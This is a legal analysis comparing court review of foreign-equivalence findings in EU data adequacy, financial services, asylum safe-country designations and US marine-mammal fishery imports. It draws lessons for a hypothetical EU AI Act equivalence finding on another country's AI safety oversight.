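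The FTC's position is harder to defend, and Christakis and colleagues do not defend it. In November 2026 Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and mainly concerned the framework's commercial side. Duball reports that her American counterpart, Alex Greenstein, saw no practical effect, arguing that a complaint must go through the company, an independent dispute body and binding arbitration before it is likely to reach the FTC. That may be true, but Article 8 of the Charter requires an independent authority however rarely people need it. By 19 November Schrems had not filed his case.

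An annulment over the FTC would probably do less damage than the previous two annulments. Standard contractual clauses have never depended on the FTC, and Executive Order 14086 protects European data whichever legal tool the exporter uses. Europeans could still use the review court, because their access rests on a separate designation by the Attorney General. Companies would have to change their paperwork, but they could still rely on the clauses, which a judgment against American surveillance law would undermine.

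### Improvement or repair

The record supports both a hopeful and a sceptical account of what litigation achieves. On the hopeful account, the first judgment won Europeans the ombudsperson and the second won them the review court, neither of which negotiation had obtained. In Schrems II, the Court listed the ombudsperson's faults, and the review court corrects them so closely that it is hard to believe it would exist without that judgment.

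On the sceptical account, the two governments repair each framework just enough to restart the flow of data. They announce a political agreement first and settle the legal details later. They make the changes without Congress, so another President can undo them, and nobody outside the agencies knows how much surveillance has changed. The European Data Protection Board said it would have been helpful to learn how the new requirements of necessity and proportionality had affected the agencies' daily operations.

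The hopeful account fits best where the Court identified a fault in an institution and the American executive could correct it alone. The sceptical account fits the legislation, since Section 702 has survived two judgments. The shrinking lifespans of the adequacy decisions do not show which account is right. Safe Harbour lasted longest because nobody brought a suitable case for thirteen years, and the Privacy Shield fell sooner because Schrems already had one under way. The present framework has survived so far partly because Latombe's challenge was narrow.

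The United States also had a strong incentive to respond, because its companies earn a great deal from European customers. Judicial discipline depended on that incentive, because the Court has no authority over American agencies and could only make it expensive for others to leave them unchanged.

### Annulling a finding about models in use

If a court annulled the sample finding, the four safety duties in Article 55 of the AI Act would immediately apply to X's developers again. There would be no legal vacuum in the Court's sense, since the Act already contains the rules. But suppose a model from X has been on sale in the EU for a year, and hospitals have built patient record software on it. Its developer has tested it for X's supervisor and never dealt with the AI Office on these duties. On the day of the judgment, the developer would probably be in breach, and the hospitals could not replace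 the model immediately.

Losing an equivalence finding would disrupt developers less under the AI Act than losing an adequacy decision disrupted data exporters under the GDPR. The developer could submit its existing tests as an alternative means of compliance. The AI Office could also decide when to act, whereas a data protection authority must suspend unlawful transfers if the exporter does not. The legislature has already accepted that developers of existing models need time, giving those with models on the market before August 2025 two years to comply with the Act.

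That flexibility has a drawback because the AI Office, unlike the authority that fined Meta, is part of the Commission. After losing an annulment case, the Commission would decide how fast to enforce the judgment's consequences. For a similar reason, Lynskey and colleagues question the wisdom of concentrating enforcement of other EU digital laws in the Commission, and their concern applies to the AI Act too.

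The Court could instead keep the finding in force for some months, as it did with the emission allowances in Borealis. Whether this would be safe depends on why the finding failed. A delay would do little harm if the Commission had merely explained itself badly, but if X's tests could not detect a model's ability to help design a pathogen, it would prolong the danger that justified the judgment. Judges might find it hard to tell these cases apart in the time available, so the recognition clause should set the rules for the transition. It could let a model stay on the market only if the developer gave the AI Office its full test results within, say, thirty days, and if the Office could halt the model at any time.

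No transition would work for some models. A company that can no longer comply with the standard contractual clauses must return or destroy the data it has received, but a developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot retrieve the copies that others have downloaded. For those models, an annulment could prevent only future releases.

The pattern of repeated repair could also carry over to AI safety equivalence findings. X's government might answer a judgment with a decree that corrected the precise fault the Court had named, and the Commission might then recognise X again. The next ruling could take years, as it did with the Privacy Shield, which the Court struck down after four years, and by then developers would have replaced the models several times. X might also have less reason to make real changes than the United States did, if X's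 developers earned little in Europe and could leave the market cheaply.

The legislature could make superficial repairs harder by having each finding expire after two years unless the Commission renewed it, and by requiring the AI Act's independent scientific panel to publish an opinion before the Commission recognised a country again. The British adequacy decisions already have expiry dates, and their renewal in 2025 shows that an expiry date guarantees only a new decision. The panel would therefore need to examine X's supervision itself, as the old working party did with foreign data protection law, and do so before the two governments announced a deal.

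## Financial services: equivalence at the Commission's discretion

The Commission has recognised foreign rules far more often in finance than in data protection. By July 2019 it had adopted over 280 equivalence decisions for more than 30 countries, according to its *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019). Around 40 provisions of EU financial law allow such decisions. Many of them followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and their main purpose is to keep failures abroad from destabilising the EU's markets. The Charter contains no right to a stable financial system, so finance shows how equivalence findings work when they are not based on a fundamental right.

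### Clearing houses and trading venues

A clearing house, or central counterparty, stands between the two sides of a trade and guarantees it to both. If a bank goes bankrupt owing €50 million on a contract, the clearing house pays the other side out of collateral it has collected from its members. This makes each trader safer but moves the risk to the clearing house. A large clearing house guarantees the trades of most big banks, so its failure could bring down several of them.

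A foreign clearing house needs two approvals before it can serve EU firms. The Commission must find its home country's rules equivalent, usually with technical advice from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and ESMA must then recognise the clearing house itself. The home rules must be legally binding, the home supervisor must enforce them, and the country must have a comparable procedure for admitting foreign clearing houses. Spatti points out that a country cannot qualify if it relies on voluntary standards or lets the industry regulate itself.

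For stock exchanges, a 2014 EU directive sets four minimum conditions. The foreign country must authorise exchanges and supervise them effectively. Exchanges must have clear rules on which securities they admit, companies must give investors regular information, and the law must prevent insider dealing and market manipulation.

In both cases the Commission compares results, so a foreign system may differ from the EU's if it fully achieves the same outcomes. The Commission also expects stronger assurances from "high-impact" countries, whose firms could do more damage in the EU. Spatti, drawing on the legal scholar Francesco Pennesi, reports that the Commission examined American clearing rules more strictly than Singapore's, although Singapore had followed the American model. This is sensible risk management, but it makes favouritism harder to prove, because the Commission can have a good reason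 to treat countries with similar laws differently.

ESMA must also sign a memorandum of understanding with the foreign supervisor on how they will cooperate. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, so if the foreign supervisor stops cooperating, the EU's only sanction is to withdraw the finding. Under a 2019 reform, ESMA directly supervises foreign clearing houses that matter to the EU's financial stability, so Spatti's statement that ESMA cannot inspect or fine foreign firms is no longer true of them. As a last resort, the EU can require such a clearing house to serve EU firms from inside the EU.

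The Commission may recognise only part of a country's system, attach conditions or set an expiry date. An expiry date can be useful when a foreign law is new and untested, though the Commission had a different reason for setting one in the Swiss case.

### The Swiss stock exchanges

Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to trade shares with an active EU market on either an EU venue or a foreign venue that the Commission considers equivalent. About 30 per cent of trading in Swiss shares took place on EU venues, according to Global Trading's *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far* (2019). That was enough to bring many Swiss shares under the rule. Without an equivalence finding, EU firms could not have traded those shares in Switzerland, where most buyers and sellers were.

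In December 2017 the European Commission concluded in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) that Swiss law met all four conditions, but it set the finding to expire after a year. The decision's preamble tied any extension to progress on a framework agreement, a treaty that would have put Switzerland's many separate agreements with the EU under common institutional rules. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission's vice-president for financial services, made the same link in a press release republished by Mondo Visione, a financial news site. The Commission had set no time limit on its findings for exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong or Australia, as a legal commentary on Mondaq notes, and it identified no fault in Swiss law or supervision that would explain the difference.

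In July 2018 Germany's financial supervisor asked for a renewal. That December the European Commission again found Swiss law equivalent but extended recognition by only six months (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047*, 2018). By then, negotiators had agreed a draft of the treaty, and the Swiss government was consulting on it at home. In June 2019 the government asked for clarifications instead of signing, and the finding lapsed on 30 June. The Swiss parliament never voted on the treaty, although Spatti attributes the lapse to its refusal to ratify it. The government abandoned the negotiations in 2021.

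Switzerland had prepared for the lapse by adopting an ordinance in November 2018 that could ban foreign venues from trading Swiss shares. The ban took effect for EU venues on 1 July 2019 (Federal Department of Finance, *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure*, 2019). According to *Look back*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the ban helped because the EU rule did not apply to shares that traded only occasionally in the EU. Once the ban had driven Swiss shares off EU venues, the rule no longer covered them, so EU firms could lawfully trade them in Switzerland without an equivalence finding.

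More than 300 Swiss shares left EU venues that day. Trading dipped slightly in the first week, but the Swiss exchange's turnover for July was 26 per cent higher than in June, according to Mondo Visione's *SIX Trading Key Figures* (2019). Turnover for January to July was still slightly below the previous year's. SIX, the company that runs the exchange, reported a rise of 8.5 per cent for the whole of 2019, so the gain came after the lapse. SIX's chief executive, Jos Dijsselhof, told Reuters that the exchange's share of trading in its listed shares had risen from 70 per cent to almost 100 per cent (Mason, *EU row with Bern*, 2019).

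Dijsselhof thought the EU had tried to hold Switzerland "hostage" and failed. He also expected long-term harm, because investors need several competing venues to get the best price. Swiss companies also lost the ability to list their shares in both Switzerland and the EU, and Loyens & Loeff point to complications in cross-border takeovers.

The dispute over share trading ended without a new equivalence finding. In March 2024 the EU limited its trading rule to shares with an identification number from the European Economic Area, which most Swiss shares do not have. Switzerland lifted its ban on EU venues in May 2025 but still wants recognition, according to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025).

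The case is strong evidence that equivalence decisions are politically fragile, because the Commission put the political condition in writing. The lapse also did not make investors safer, since the Commission had twice found Swiss supervision effective.

### Withdrawals and renewals

Switzerland's loss of equivalence is unusual. In July 2019 the Commission repealed five equivalence findings on credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay. According to BIIA, a business information trade body, these were the first financial equivalence findings the Commission had withdrawn. Together with the Swiss lapse, that makes six losses against more than 280 decisions adopted, or about 2 per cent. The percentage is rough because the total includes some decisions that had expired or been replaced. It also leaves out countries that the Commission never recognised.

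The five repeals had a technical reason, which was that the EU had tightened its rules on rating agencies in 2013 and Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore no longer met the standard. The five countries decided that too little business was at stake to justify changing their laws. The Commission warned them and gave them a chance to respond. It renewed its findings for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States.

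These withdrawals also had little practical effect. The law firm A&O Shearman mentions only Mexican, American and Japanese agencies that used their countries' findings to obtain ESMA certification. Agencies elsewhere could still have an EU agency endorse their ratings, and the Singapore authorities expected no effect on business.

Giving up clearing in London would have been much harder. When the United Kingdom left the single market at the end of 2020, its financial rules were still largely copies of the EU's. Yet a few months later it held only two of 39 possible equivalence findings (Thomadakis, 2021). One covered clearing houses. The Commission had adopted it on 21 September 2020 (White & Case, 2021) and extended it in 2022. The Commission lists a further decision from January 2025, which runs until June 2028.

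Wang (2026), in *The role of the European Union equivalence regime in global capital markets*, attributes the contrast to how much the EU depended on each British market. The EU depended little on British share trading, so it could refuse to recognise it, but it relied heavily on London for clearing. British rules matched the EU's in both fields, so their quality cannot explain the difference. Despite the EU's dependence, the clearing finding remained temporary, and in *Unlocking Growth Through a Stronger UK-EU Financial Services Partnership* (June 2026) the industry body UK Finance was still asking for one without a time limit.

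In banking, the greater worry is that equivalence findings go unreviewed. The Commission recognised bank supervision in 17 jurisdictions as equivalent in 2014 and has since added nine. All 26 are still on the list, including China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. They may all have kept up with EU standards, but the European Banking Authority (EBA) did not survey the whole group until 2024 and 2025, and then only by questionnaire. The EBA acknowledges that it relied mainly on the countries' own answers, did not verify them independently and could not check enforcement on site (EBA, 2025). Its full report is confidential. On this evidence, a financial equivalence finding is more likely to go unexamined for years than to end because of a political dispute.

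### Why courts play a small part

Court judgments have shaped the law on data adequacy, but Spatti's account of financial equivalence discusses no judgment on an equivalence finding. She also observes that the Court of Justice has never referred to equivalence as a principle of the EU's external relations. There may be cases that attracted little attention, but courts appear to constrain the Commission much less in finance than in data protection, and the lack of a right only partly explains this.

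An overly generous equivalence finding may harm nobody for years. If a foreign clearing house holds too little collateral, its weakness may not show until a crisis, when losses spread through banks to their customers and perhaps to taxpayers. Before then, a saver could not show individual concern or any change in her legal position. The banks that use the clearing house know much more about it, but they want to keep their access. A rival clearing house in Frankfurt would have a motive to sue, but it would have to show that the finding directly concerned it.

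Member states can always sue, and the United Kingdom once did so in a related dispute. In 2011 the European Central Bank published a policy requiring clearing houses that handled large volumes of euro trades to be in the euro area. The United Kingdom challenged it, and in 2015 the General Court annulled the requirement because the bank had no power to impose it. The United Kingdom lost its automatic right to sue when it left the EU.

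A foreign country that wants recognition has little it can challenge in court. The European Commission maintains that a country has no right to an assessment, or to an equivalence finding even if it meets all the criteria. EU courts can rule against an institution for failing to act only if it had a duty to act. The Venezuela judgment suggests that a country can contest a withdrawal, but the Swiss finding expired on a date the Commission had set in December 2018, so there was no withdrawal to contest. To contest that date, Switzerland would have had to challenge the decision that had just extended its recognition, and do so within about two months.

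SIX's exchange would have been better placed to challenge the decision. The annex names it, which would have helped it show individual concern. It could also have argued that the Commission had misused its powers by finding every legal condition met and then limiting the finding for an unrelated purpose. But if the judges had held that the time limit could not be separated from the rest of the decision, a successful challenge could have ended the exchange's recognition. Once the finding lapsed, the exchange's business grew, so it had even less reason to go to court.

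Switzerland might have had a claim under world trade law. Spatti, again drawing on Pennesi, argues that the General Agreement on Trade in Services forbids the Commission from discriminating between countries in its equivalence decisions, except for prudential reasons such as protecting financial stability. A stalled treaty on institutions is hard to present as a prudential reason. But only governments can bring such claims, and the proceedings take a long time.

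### The argument over discretion

Spatti argues that fundamental rights probably explain why the Commission has less discretion over data. This seems right for findings that are too generous. But fundamental rights give much less protection against political refusals, and no country is entitled to a data adequacy decision either. Schrems I would probably not have stopped the Commission from giving an adequacy decision an expiry date and letting it lapse in a dispute over a framework agreement.

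Pennesi (2021), in an article also called *Equivalence in the area of financial services*, considers three of the EU's safeguards ineffective against risks from abroad: the initial assessment of foreign rules, the power to withdraw access, and direct supervision of the most important foreign firms. He suggests either strengthening them and replacing the present patchwork of procedures with a common one, or following the American model, under which foreign firms register with the host country's authorities and remain subject to its rules. For AI, the second option would keep X's developers answerable to the AI Office.

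The Commission defends its flexibility by arguing that the risks of financial activities differ so much that a single procedure would be extremely difficult to apply. The European Capital Markets Institute (ECMI) describes equivalence as an efficient way to keep global markets from fragmenting, and argues that no other jurisdiction opens so many financial activities to foreign firms. These arguments support varying the assessment with the risk, but they do not require the Commission to consider unrelated disputes.

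The Commission responds that a country's record on money laundering, tax and sanctions indicates how much risk its firms bring to the EU. That is plausible for money laundering, since a supervisor that overlooks criminal funds may overlook other things. But the argument does not explain the Swiss decisions, because the framework agreement had no bearing on how well Switzerland supervised its exchanges.

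### What finance suggests about country X

Country X's AI developers resemble foreign clearing houses in several ways. A few firms create most of the danger, a failure could hurt people who never dealt with them, and the EU would depend on a foreign supervisor that holds much of the evidence. For the sample finding, the Commission would probably want the tools it uses for clearing houses, including a test of outcomes, a cooperation agreement and an expiry date.

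But financial supervisors have more to compare, because they share international standards, such as the Basel rules on bank capital, and can measure much of what matters. EU law, for instance, requires a clearing house to hold enough resources to survive the default of the two members to which it is most exposed. No agreed measure of this kind exists for a model's ability to help make a pathogen. Money can also compensate for many financial losses, and central banks can lend to a clearing house in trouble. However, a challenger to the sample finding could at least invoke the right to life, which has no counterpart in a dispute over share trading.

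X could not copy Switzerland's countermeasure, because Article 55 of the AI Act applies to any advanced model that a developer offers in the EU, regardless of X's law. If the Commission let the finding lapse over steel tariffs, X's developers would have to comply with the EU's safety duties or leave the market. That would be unfair to X and bad for its European customers, but it would not make anyone in the EU less safe. The Commission would endanger people if, for political reasons, it granted X an undeserved finding or kept one after X's oversight had deteriorated.

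The London case suggests that the Commission might well keep such a finding. If European hospitals and companies had built their systems on X's models, withdrawing the finding would disrupt them immediately, while the danger it averted would remain uncertain. Under its principle of proportionality, the Commission would have to apply its strictest assessment to the country with the most powerful developers, whose models would also be the hardest for Europeans to replace.

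At present that country is the United States. On 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). A federal government that held to this position could not meet the requirements for equivalence in finance, which include binding rules and effective supervision. California and New York do have binding rules, and the Commission could recognise part of the country's system, as it does in finance. But Congress could override the state laws, which would remove the basis for the finding.

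The US government might instead press the Commission to accept voluntary commitments by American developers. If the recognition clause required binding duties, as financial equivalence does, a court could annul an equivalence finding based on them without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. If the clause required only a comparable level of safety, the Commission could argue that the commitments achieved this, and a court would probably defer to the Commission.

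## Safe countries and fishery imports: findings struck down with and without a rights basis

Judges have rarely reviewed financial equivalence findings, but they have repeatedly struck down findings about foreign countries in asylum law and fishery imports. In asylum law, a state can designate another country as safe, and people whose claims suffer can invoke the right not to be sent back to persecution or torture. Under the US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972, a foreign fishery can sell to Americans only if its country's rules protect whales, dolphins and other marine mammals about as well as American rules do. No human right is at stake in the fishery findings. Both fields have written conditions and people willing to sue, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what a rights basis adds.

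### Safe countries of origin

A state that designates a country as a safe country of origin presumes that people from there do not need asylum. Applicants can rebut the presumption, but the state may decide their claims under an accelerated procedure. Peers (2024), a professor of EU law, explains that states need not let these applicants stay during an appeal, as long as a court can rule on whether they may. A mistaken designation can therefore deprive someone of the chance to wait in safety for a judgment.

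A 2013 EU directive governed safe-country designations until June 2026. A country qualified if people there generally and consistently faced no persecution, torture or indiscriminate violence in armed conflict. Like the right to life, this test set a minimum and did not require comparing the country's protection with the EU's.

In case C-406/22, a Moldovan had applied for asylum in the Czech Republic, which considered Moldova safe apart from the breakaway region of Transnistria. The Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that a safe-country designation must cover a country's whole territory. Moldova had suspended some of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, but Agence Europe's *EU law does not allow Member States to designate only part* reports that this did not in itself rule out a designation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asylum policy*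 (2024), a national judge reviewing a refusal of asylum must raise a breach of the designation rules even if the applicant has not.

The directive required judges to examine the facts and the law as they stood on the day of the judgment. A Czech judge would therefore have to consider a coup that took place after the designation, unlike the General Court in Latombe, which disregarded later events.

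Two weeks after the Czech ruling, a court in Rome relied on it in refusing to approve the detention of asylum seekers in Italy's new centres in Albania. The Italian government responded by moving its list of safe countries from a ministerial decree into legislation. Civil MRCC's *European Court of Justice* recounts that Italy then sent a second group to Albania, including the two Bangladeshi men whose cases became Alace and Canpelli. The Rome court asked the Court of Justice whether a legislature could designate safe countries and whether an ordinary judge could review the designation.

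The Court of Justice ruled in August 2025 that a legislature may designate safe countries if judges can effectively review whether the designation meets the conditions in EU law. The applicant and the judge must both have sufficient access to the sources used for the designation, as EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, notes in its summary. Italy had not disclosed any sources in its legislation. Judges may also use reliable information they find themselves, provided both sides can comment on it.

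The Court also ruled that a state may not designate a country as safe if that country fails to meet the conditions for certain categories of people. If a country protects most of its population but persecutes gay people, for example, a state cannot call it safe and make an exception for them. Verfassungsblog's *Safe for Everyone* (2025) points out that the Court went further than Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who had been willing to allow such exceptions. Brussels Signal's *Landmark ECJ rulings drastically expand migrants rights and limit state discretion* (2025) quotes Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who called the ruling "surprising" and accused the judges of taking over politicians' responsibilities.

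### How legislatures answered

The British government had planned to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims and host those it accepted. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held the policy unlawful because there was a real risk that Rwanda would wrongly reject refugees and return them to the countries they had fled. The judges said a court must decide for itself whether such a risk exists, not just whether the government's view is reasonable.

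The Court relied heavily on evidence from the UN refugee agency. Between 2020 and 2022, Rwanda had rejected every asylum claim it decided from Afghans, Syrians and Yemenis. It had also broken promises to Israel, made under an earlier agreement, that were similar to those it later made to the United Kingdom. The Court accepted that Rwanda had made the later promises in good faith, but doubted that its asylum system yet allowed it to keep them.

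The two governments signed a treaty in December 2023 meant to correct these faults. The British Parliament then passed the Safety of Rwanda Act in April 2024. It required officials and judges to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as safe, and it barred judges from considering the danger the Supreme Court had found, that Rwanda would send people on to another country. A person could still present compelling evidence about their own circumstances. The Labour government elected that July abandoned the scheme before anyone had been forcibly sent to Rwanda, and Parliament later repealed the Act.

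The EU's response was milder. On the day of the Alace judgment, ANSA's *Judges must be able to assess safe countries* reported that the Court's conditions would apply only until a new EU regulation took effect. That regulation, which replaced the 2013 directive in June 2026, lets states designate a country as safe with exceptions for parts of its territory and for clearly identifiable groups. In April 2025 the Commission proposed a common EU list of safe countries, including Bangladesh, and the Parliament and the Council agreed on the list that December. A national judge who doubts an entry on the list must refer the question to the Court of Justice.

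The legislature could reverse the rulings on regions and groups because they rested largely on the wording of the directive. An earlier directive had let states designate part of a country, and the Court gave weight to the removal of this option from the 2013 text. But the legislature could not have gone as far as the British Parliament. The Charter forbids sending anyone to a country where they face a serious risk of torture, and the Court of Justice can annul an EU regulation that violates the Charter, whereas British judges cannot annul an Act of Parliament.

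### When a foreign fishery may sell to Americans

The Marine Mammal Protection Act deals with bycatch, the animals that fishing nets accidentally trap and injure or drown. It requires the US government to ban imports of fish caught with equipment that kills or seriously injures ocean mammals "in excess of United States standards". The National Marine Fisheries Service, the agency responsible, did not issue detailed import rules until 2016. Under those rules, each exporting nation must apply for a comparability finding for each of its fisheries.

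The exporting nation must show that it has prohibited the deliberate killing of marine mammals and that its programme against bycatch is "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one. Its rules may be completely different if they achieve comparable results. The exporting government bears the burden of proof because the Act requires the agency to insist on "reasonable proof" of how the fishing affects marine mammals.

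American law uses a benchmark called the potential biological removal level, which is the largest number of animals that people can remove from a population each year while still letting it reach or keep a healthy size. The agency multiplies the minimum population by half the maximum growth rate and by a recovery factor, which is lower for endangered species. For the Māui dolphin, which lives only off New Zealand, it used a population of 54, a growth rate of 0.04 and a recovery factor of 0.1. This gives 54 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.11 deaths a year, which is about one death every nine years. The Act's longer-term goal is a tenth of that level.

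Conservation groups can enforce these rules in the US Court of International Trade, which hears cases about import bans. Like all claimants in US federal courts, they need standing. A claimant must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct causes and that a judgment would probably relieve. The Supreme Court held in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992) that people who hoped to see endangered animals abroad "some day" lacked standing, so groups now look for members with firm travel plans.

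### The vaquita and the Māui dolphin

The vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, lives only in the northern Gulf of California, in Mexico. A 1997 survey estimated its population at 567. By 2018 about 15 remained, and the population was shrinking by almost half each year. Nobody disputed that vaquitas were dying out because they drown in gillnets, which hang in the water like walls. Mexico had banned most gillnets from the area in 2017, but it exempted two kinds of fishing, and illegal netting continued.

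In NRDC v. Ross, the Natural Resources Defense Council and two other groups asked for a ban on importing fish caught with gillnets in the vaquita's range. One of their members planned to return to the Gulf of California in early 2019 to look for vaquitas. The government argued that its 2016 rules gave foreign fisheries five years to prepare. Judge Gary Katzmann (2018), in *Opinion*, replied that an agency cannot exempt itself from a duty imposed by Congress, and he ordered the ban while the case was pending. That November an appeals court declined to lift it, according to NRDC's *Court of Appeals Upholds U.S. Ban on Mexican Seafood Imports*. The government widened the ban in 2020, which ended the dispute. The species has narrowly survived, though the judge had warned that it would probably be extinct by 2021 if the netting continued at the same rate.

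The evidence about the Māui dolphin was more contested. In Sea Shepherd New Zealand v. United States, the claimants said the population had fallen from 2,000 in 1970 to 57 in 2016, while the two governments said it had fallen from about 200 to 63. The Fisheries Service had found New Zealand's rules comparable in 2020, but in November 2022 Katzmann (2022), in *Opinion*, ordered another temporary import ban, which covered nine species of fish from two fisheries, as Lewis & Clark Law School's *Continuing our Campaign to Protect Māui Dolphins* explains.

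The ban ended in April 2024 because the agency made a new finding in New Zealand's favour. A New Zealand group, Māui and Hector's Dolphin Defenders, challenged that finding too. Choe-Groves (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, set it aside as arbitrary. The agency had explained its decision in seven pages that cited no evidence from its own files and gave the number of dolphins as 43, a typing error for 54. It claimed that New Zealand monitored 90 per cent of the fishing in the dolphins' habitat, but did not discuss charts suggesting that the figure might be between 50 and 70 per cent, or as low as 2 per cent. New Zealand had answered "no" when asked whether any overarching regulation aimed to bring bycatch close to zero.

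The judge faulted the agency for not explaining why it preferred an estimate of 54 dolphins to a scientific committee's estimate of 48, but she did not decide how many there were. Under the agency's own formula, using 48 instead of 54 would lower the limit from one death in nine years to about one in ten. She refused to order an import ban because the agency had not denied New Zealand a finding. The claimants' lawyers nevertheless announced, in Earthjustice's *Court rules U.S. unlawfully authorized seafood imports that threaten Māui dolphin*, that the imports were no longer authorised.

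In March 2026 the agency recognised New Zealand again, this time in a 67-page memorandum. The group sued again and asked for a temporary ban. In July the same judge refused it because the agency had now explained its decision and the claimants had not shown that they would probably win (Choe-Groves, *Opinion and Order*, 2026). The case continues.

New Zealand's fishing rules played little part in this change. Its director of fisheries management said the country had not changed any relevant fishing measures during the 17 months of the ban, and the claimants accepted that its rules on Māui dolphins dated from 2020. The agency estimated bycatch at 0.056 Māui dolphins a year, or one every 18 years. That is about half the removal level but roughly five times the stricter American goal. The judge accepted the agency's argument that the import rules do not require a "like for like" match.

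### Every exporting nation at once

These cases concerned single species. The import rules as a whole remained unused because the agency kept extending foreign fisheries' exemption period. Three conservation groups sued in August 2024, and the government settled in January 2025, promising to assess every exporting nation by September. The 2016 rules had also resulted from a settlement. Katzmann's *Opinion and Order* (2026) notes that the Act's import provisions took full effect only because of this litigation, more than fifty years after Congress passed them.

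NOAA Fisheries assessed about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations and refused 240 of them, nearly 10 per cent (NOAA Fisheries, *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*). It approved all the fisheries of 89 nations and some of the fisheries of 34 others (NOAA Fisheries, 2025). The other 12 nations, including Russia, Namibia and Venezuela, lost access for all their fisheries, though four of them had never applied, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Seafood Import Prohibitions under the Marine Mammal Protection Act Import Provisions*.

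American importers went to court as well, with the National Fisheries Institute and several crab companies suing on 9 October 2025. The institute said the refusals would have blocked as much as 89 per cent of imports of pasteurised blue swimming crab, as reported in SeafoodSource's *US court dismisses NGO lawsuit opposing swimming crab imports*. Three weeks after the suit was filed, the government agreed to suspend the bans on crab from Vietnam, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and the Philippines while it reconsidered. The conservation groups objected that this broke their own settlement. Before the court could rule, the agency approved the first three countries and again refused the Philippines, whose crab has been banned since June 2026. Both sides then agreed that there was nothing left to decide.

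In May 2026 the same three groups brought another case, which is still open, challenging findings for fisheries in eight places, including Norway, India and the United Kingdom. In July the agency asked the public how it might change the process, which it described as "resource-intensive and operationally complex".

### What the right adds

The table compares the two kinds of safe-country case with the fishery cases.

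| | EU safe countries of origin | Rwanda | US fishery imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No general persecution, torture or indiscriminate violence | No real risk that Rwanda would return refugees to danger | Rules comparable in effectiveness to American ones |
| Claimant | Asylum seekers | Asylum seekers | Conservation groups with affected members, and importers |
| Intensity of review | Full, on current facts | Full, with judges assessing the risk themselves | Lenient, with judges checking the agency's evidence and reasons |
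| Result | Designations that left out regions or groups failed | The policy was unlawful | Two temporary import bans and one annulled finding |
| Political response | A regulation that allows such exceptions | An Act that declared Rwanda safe, since repealed | Delay, settlements and longer explanations |

The fishery cases show that a court can strike down a finding about a foreign country without any rights basis. They also suggest that courts can do more when a statute imposes a firm duty. Because Congress had written that the government "shall ban" offending imports, the judge in the vaquita case could order a ban, whereas EU financial law leaves the Commission free to decide whether to recognise a country. But the duty to ban had existed since 1972 and had little effect until people sued to enforce it. Most of the pressure on the agency came from a few organisations that were willing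 to sue repeatedly.

A rights basis makes more difference to what a government must do after losing. The Fisheries Service could repair its finding about New Zealand by writing a better memorandum. Italy could not have defended its designation of Bangladesh as a safe country that way, because a judge who found that Bangladesh failed to protect certain groups would have had to reject the designation however much documentation supported it. The United Kingdom also needed more than better reasons, so it negotiated a treaty and then restricted what judges could consider.

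Some of this difference comes from the legal systems. American judges apply the same lenient standard to most decisions by federal agencies, including many that affect people's safety. EU judges review most technical findings only for manifest error. The directive also expressly required a full examination of asylum claims, and a legislature could require the same in a field with no rights basis. The Charter, however, adds protection that the EU legislature cannot repeal by ordinary legislation. If the ban on torture had appeared only in the directive, the new regulation could have weakened it along with the rules on regions and groups.

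Basing a finding on rights did not keep it free of politics either. The Safety of Rwanda Act was at least as political as the settlement over crab imports, and it went further by requiring judges to treat Rwanda as a safe country.

### Treating country X like a fishery

For the sample finding, the most useful part of the fishery model is the burden of proof. X's government would have to show that its oversight worked, and a challenger would only have to point out what X had not shown. The dolphin group similarly won in 2025 without establishing the size of the population.

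The burden achieves little, however, if judges accept weak proof. In 2026 the Fisheries Service still relied on bycatch estimates based on data from the 2020–21 fishing season, and the judge thought it had reasonably explained why. Old data on dolphins has some value because their populations change slowly, but a test of AI models from 2021 would be of almost no use in assessing those on sale in 2026. An EU recognition clause should therefore require X to submit results for the models its developers currently offer, and to update those results with each major release.

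The approach of recognising one fishery at a time would also suit AI. The Commission could recognise only the developers that X's supervisor had examined. The Fisheries Service found it hard to assess 2,500 fisheries, but only a few companies build the most capable models.

A counterpart to the removal level is much harder to find for AI safety. The limit on dolphin deaths gives a judge a measure for assessing the foreign country, although the deaths are too rare to estimate by counting. New Zealand says the last confirmed death that it attributes to commercial fishing was in 2012, so the estimate of 0.056 a year comes from a statistical model based on where the dolphins live and where boats set their nets. Nobody can calculate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe in this way, because no one has observed a population of similar disasters or knows how often a dangerous capability leads to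 one. Incident reports and near misses could eventually provide some data. Until then, a numerical limit in the statute would have to apply to something measurable, such as how often an AI model gives useful help with a dangerous task in a standard test.

The same problem affects temporary orders. The vaquita judge could act quickly because the animals were visibly dying. In the Māui dolphin case, the court agreed in 2026 that a dolphin's death would be irreparable but was not persuaded that one was likely to die before the final judgment. Someone seeking to suspend the sample finding would find it even harder to show that irreparable harm was likely before then.

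Standing would be a serious obstacle in the United States. If Congress banned AI models from countries without comparable oversight and an agency then approved country X, the Court of International Trade probably could not hear a challenge, because its jurisdiction over import bans excludes bans that protect public health or safety. The case would go to an ordinary federal court, where an opponent of the approval would still have to show a concrete injury. In a fishery case, a person who travels to Mexico to watch porpoises can do so. A person who fears that X's models will help someone start a pandemic has far more to lose, but a judge may well call the danger speculative.

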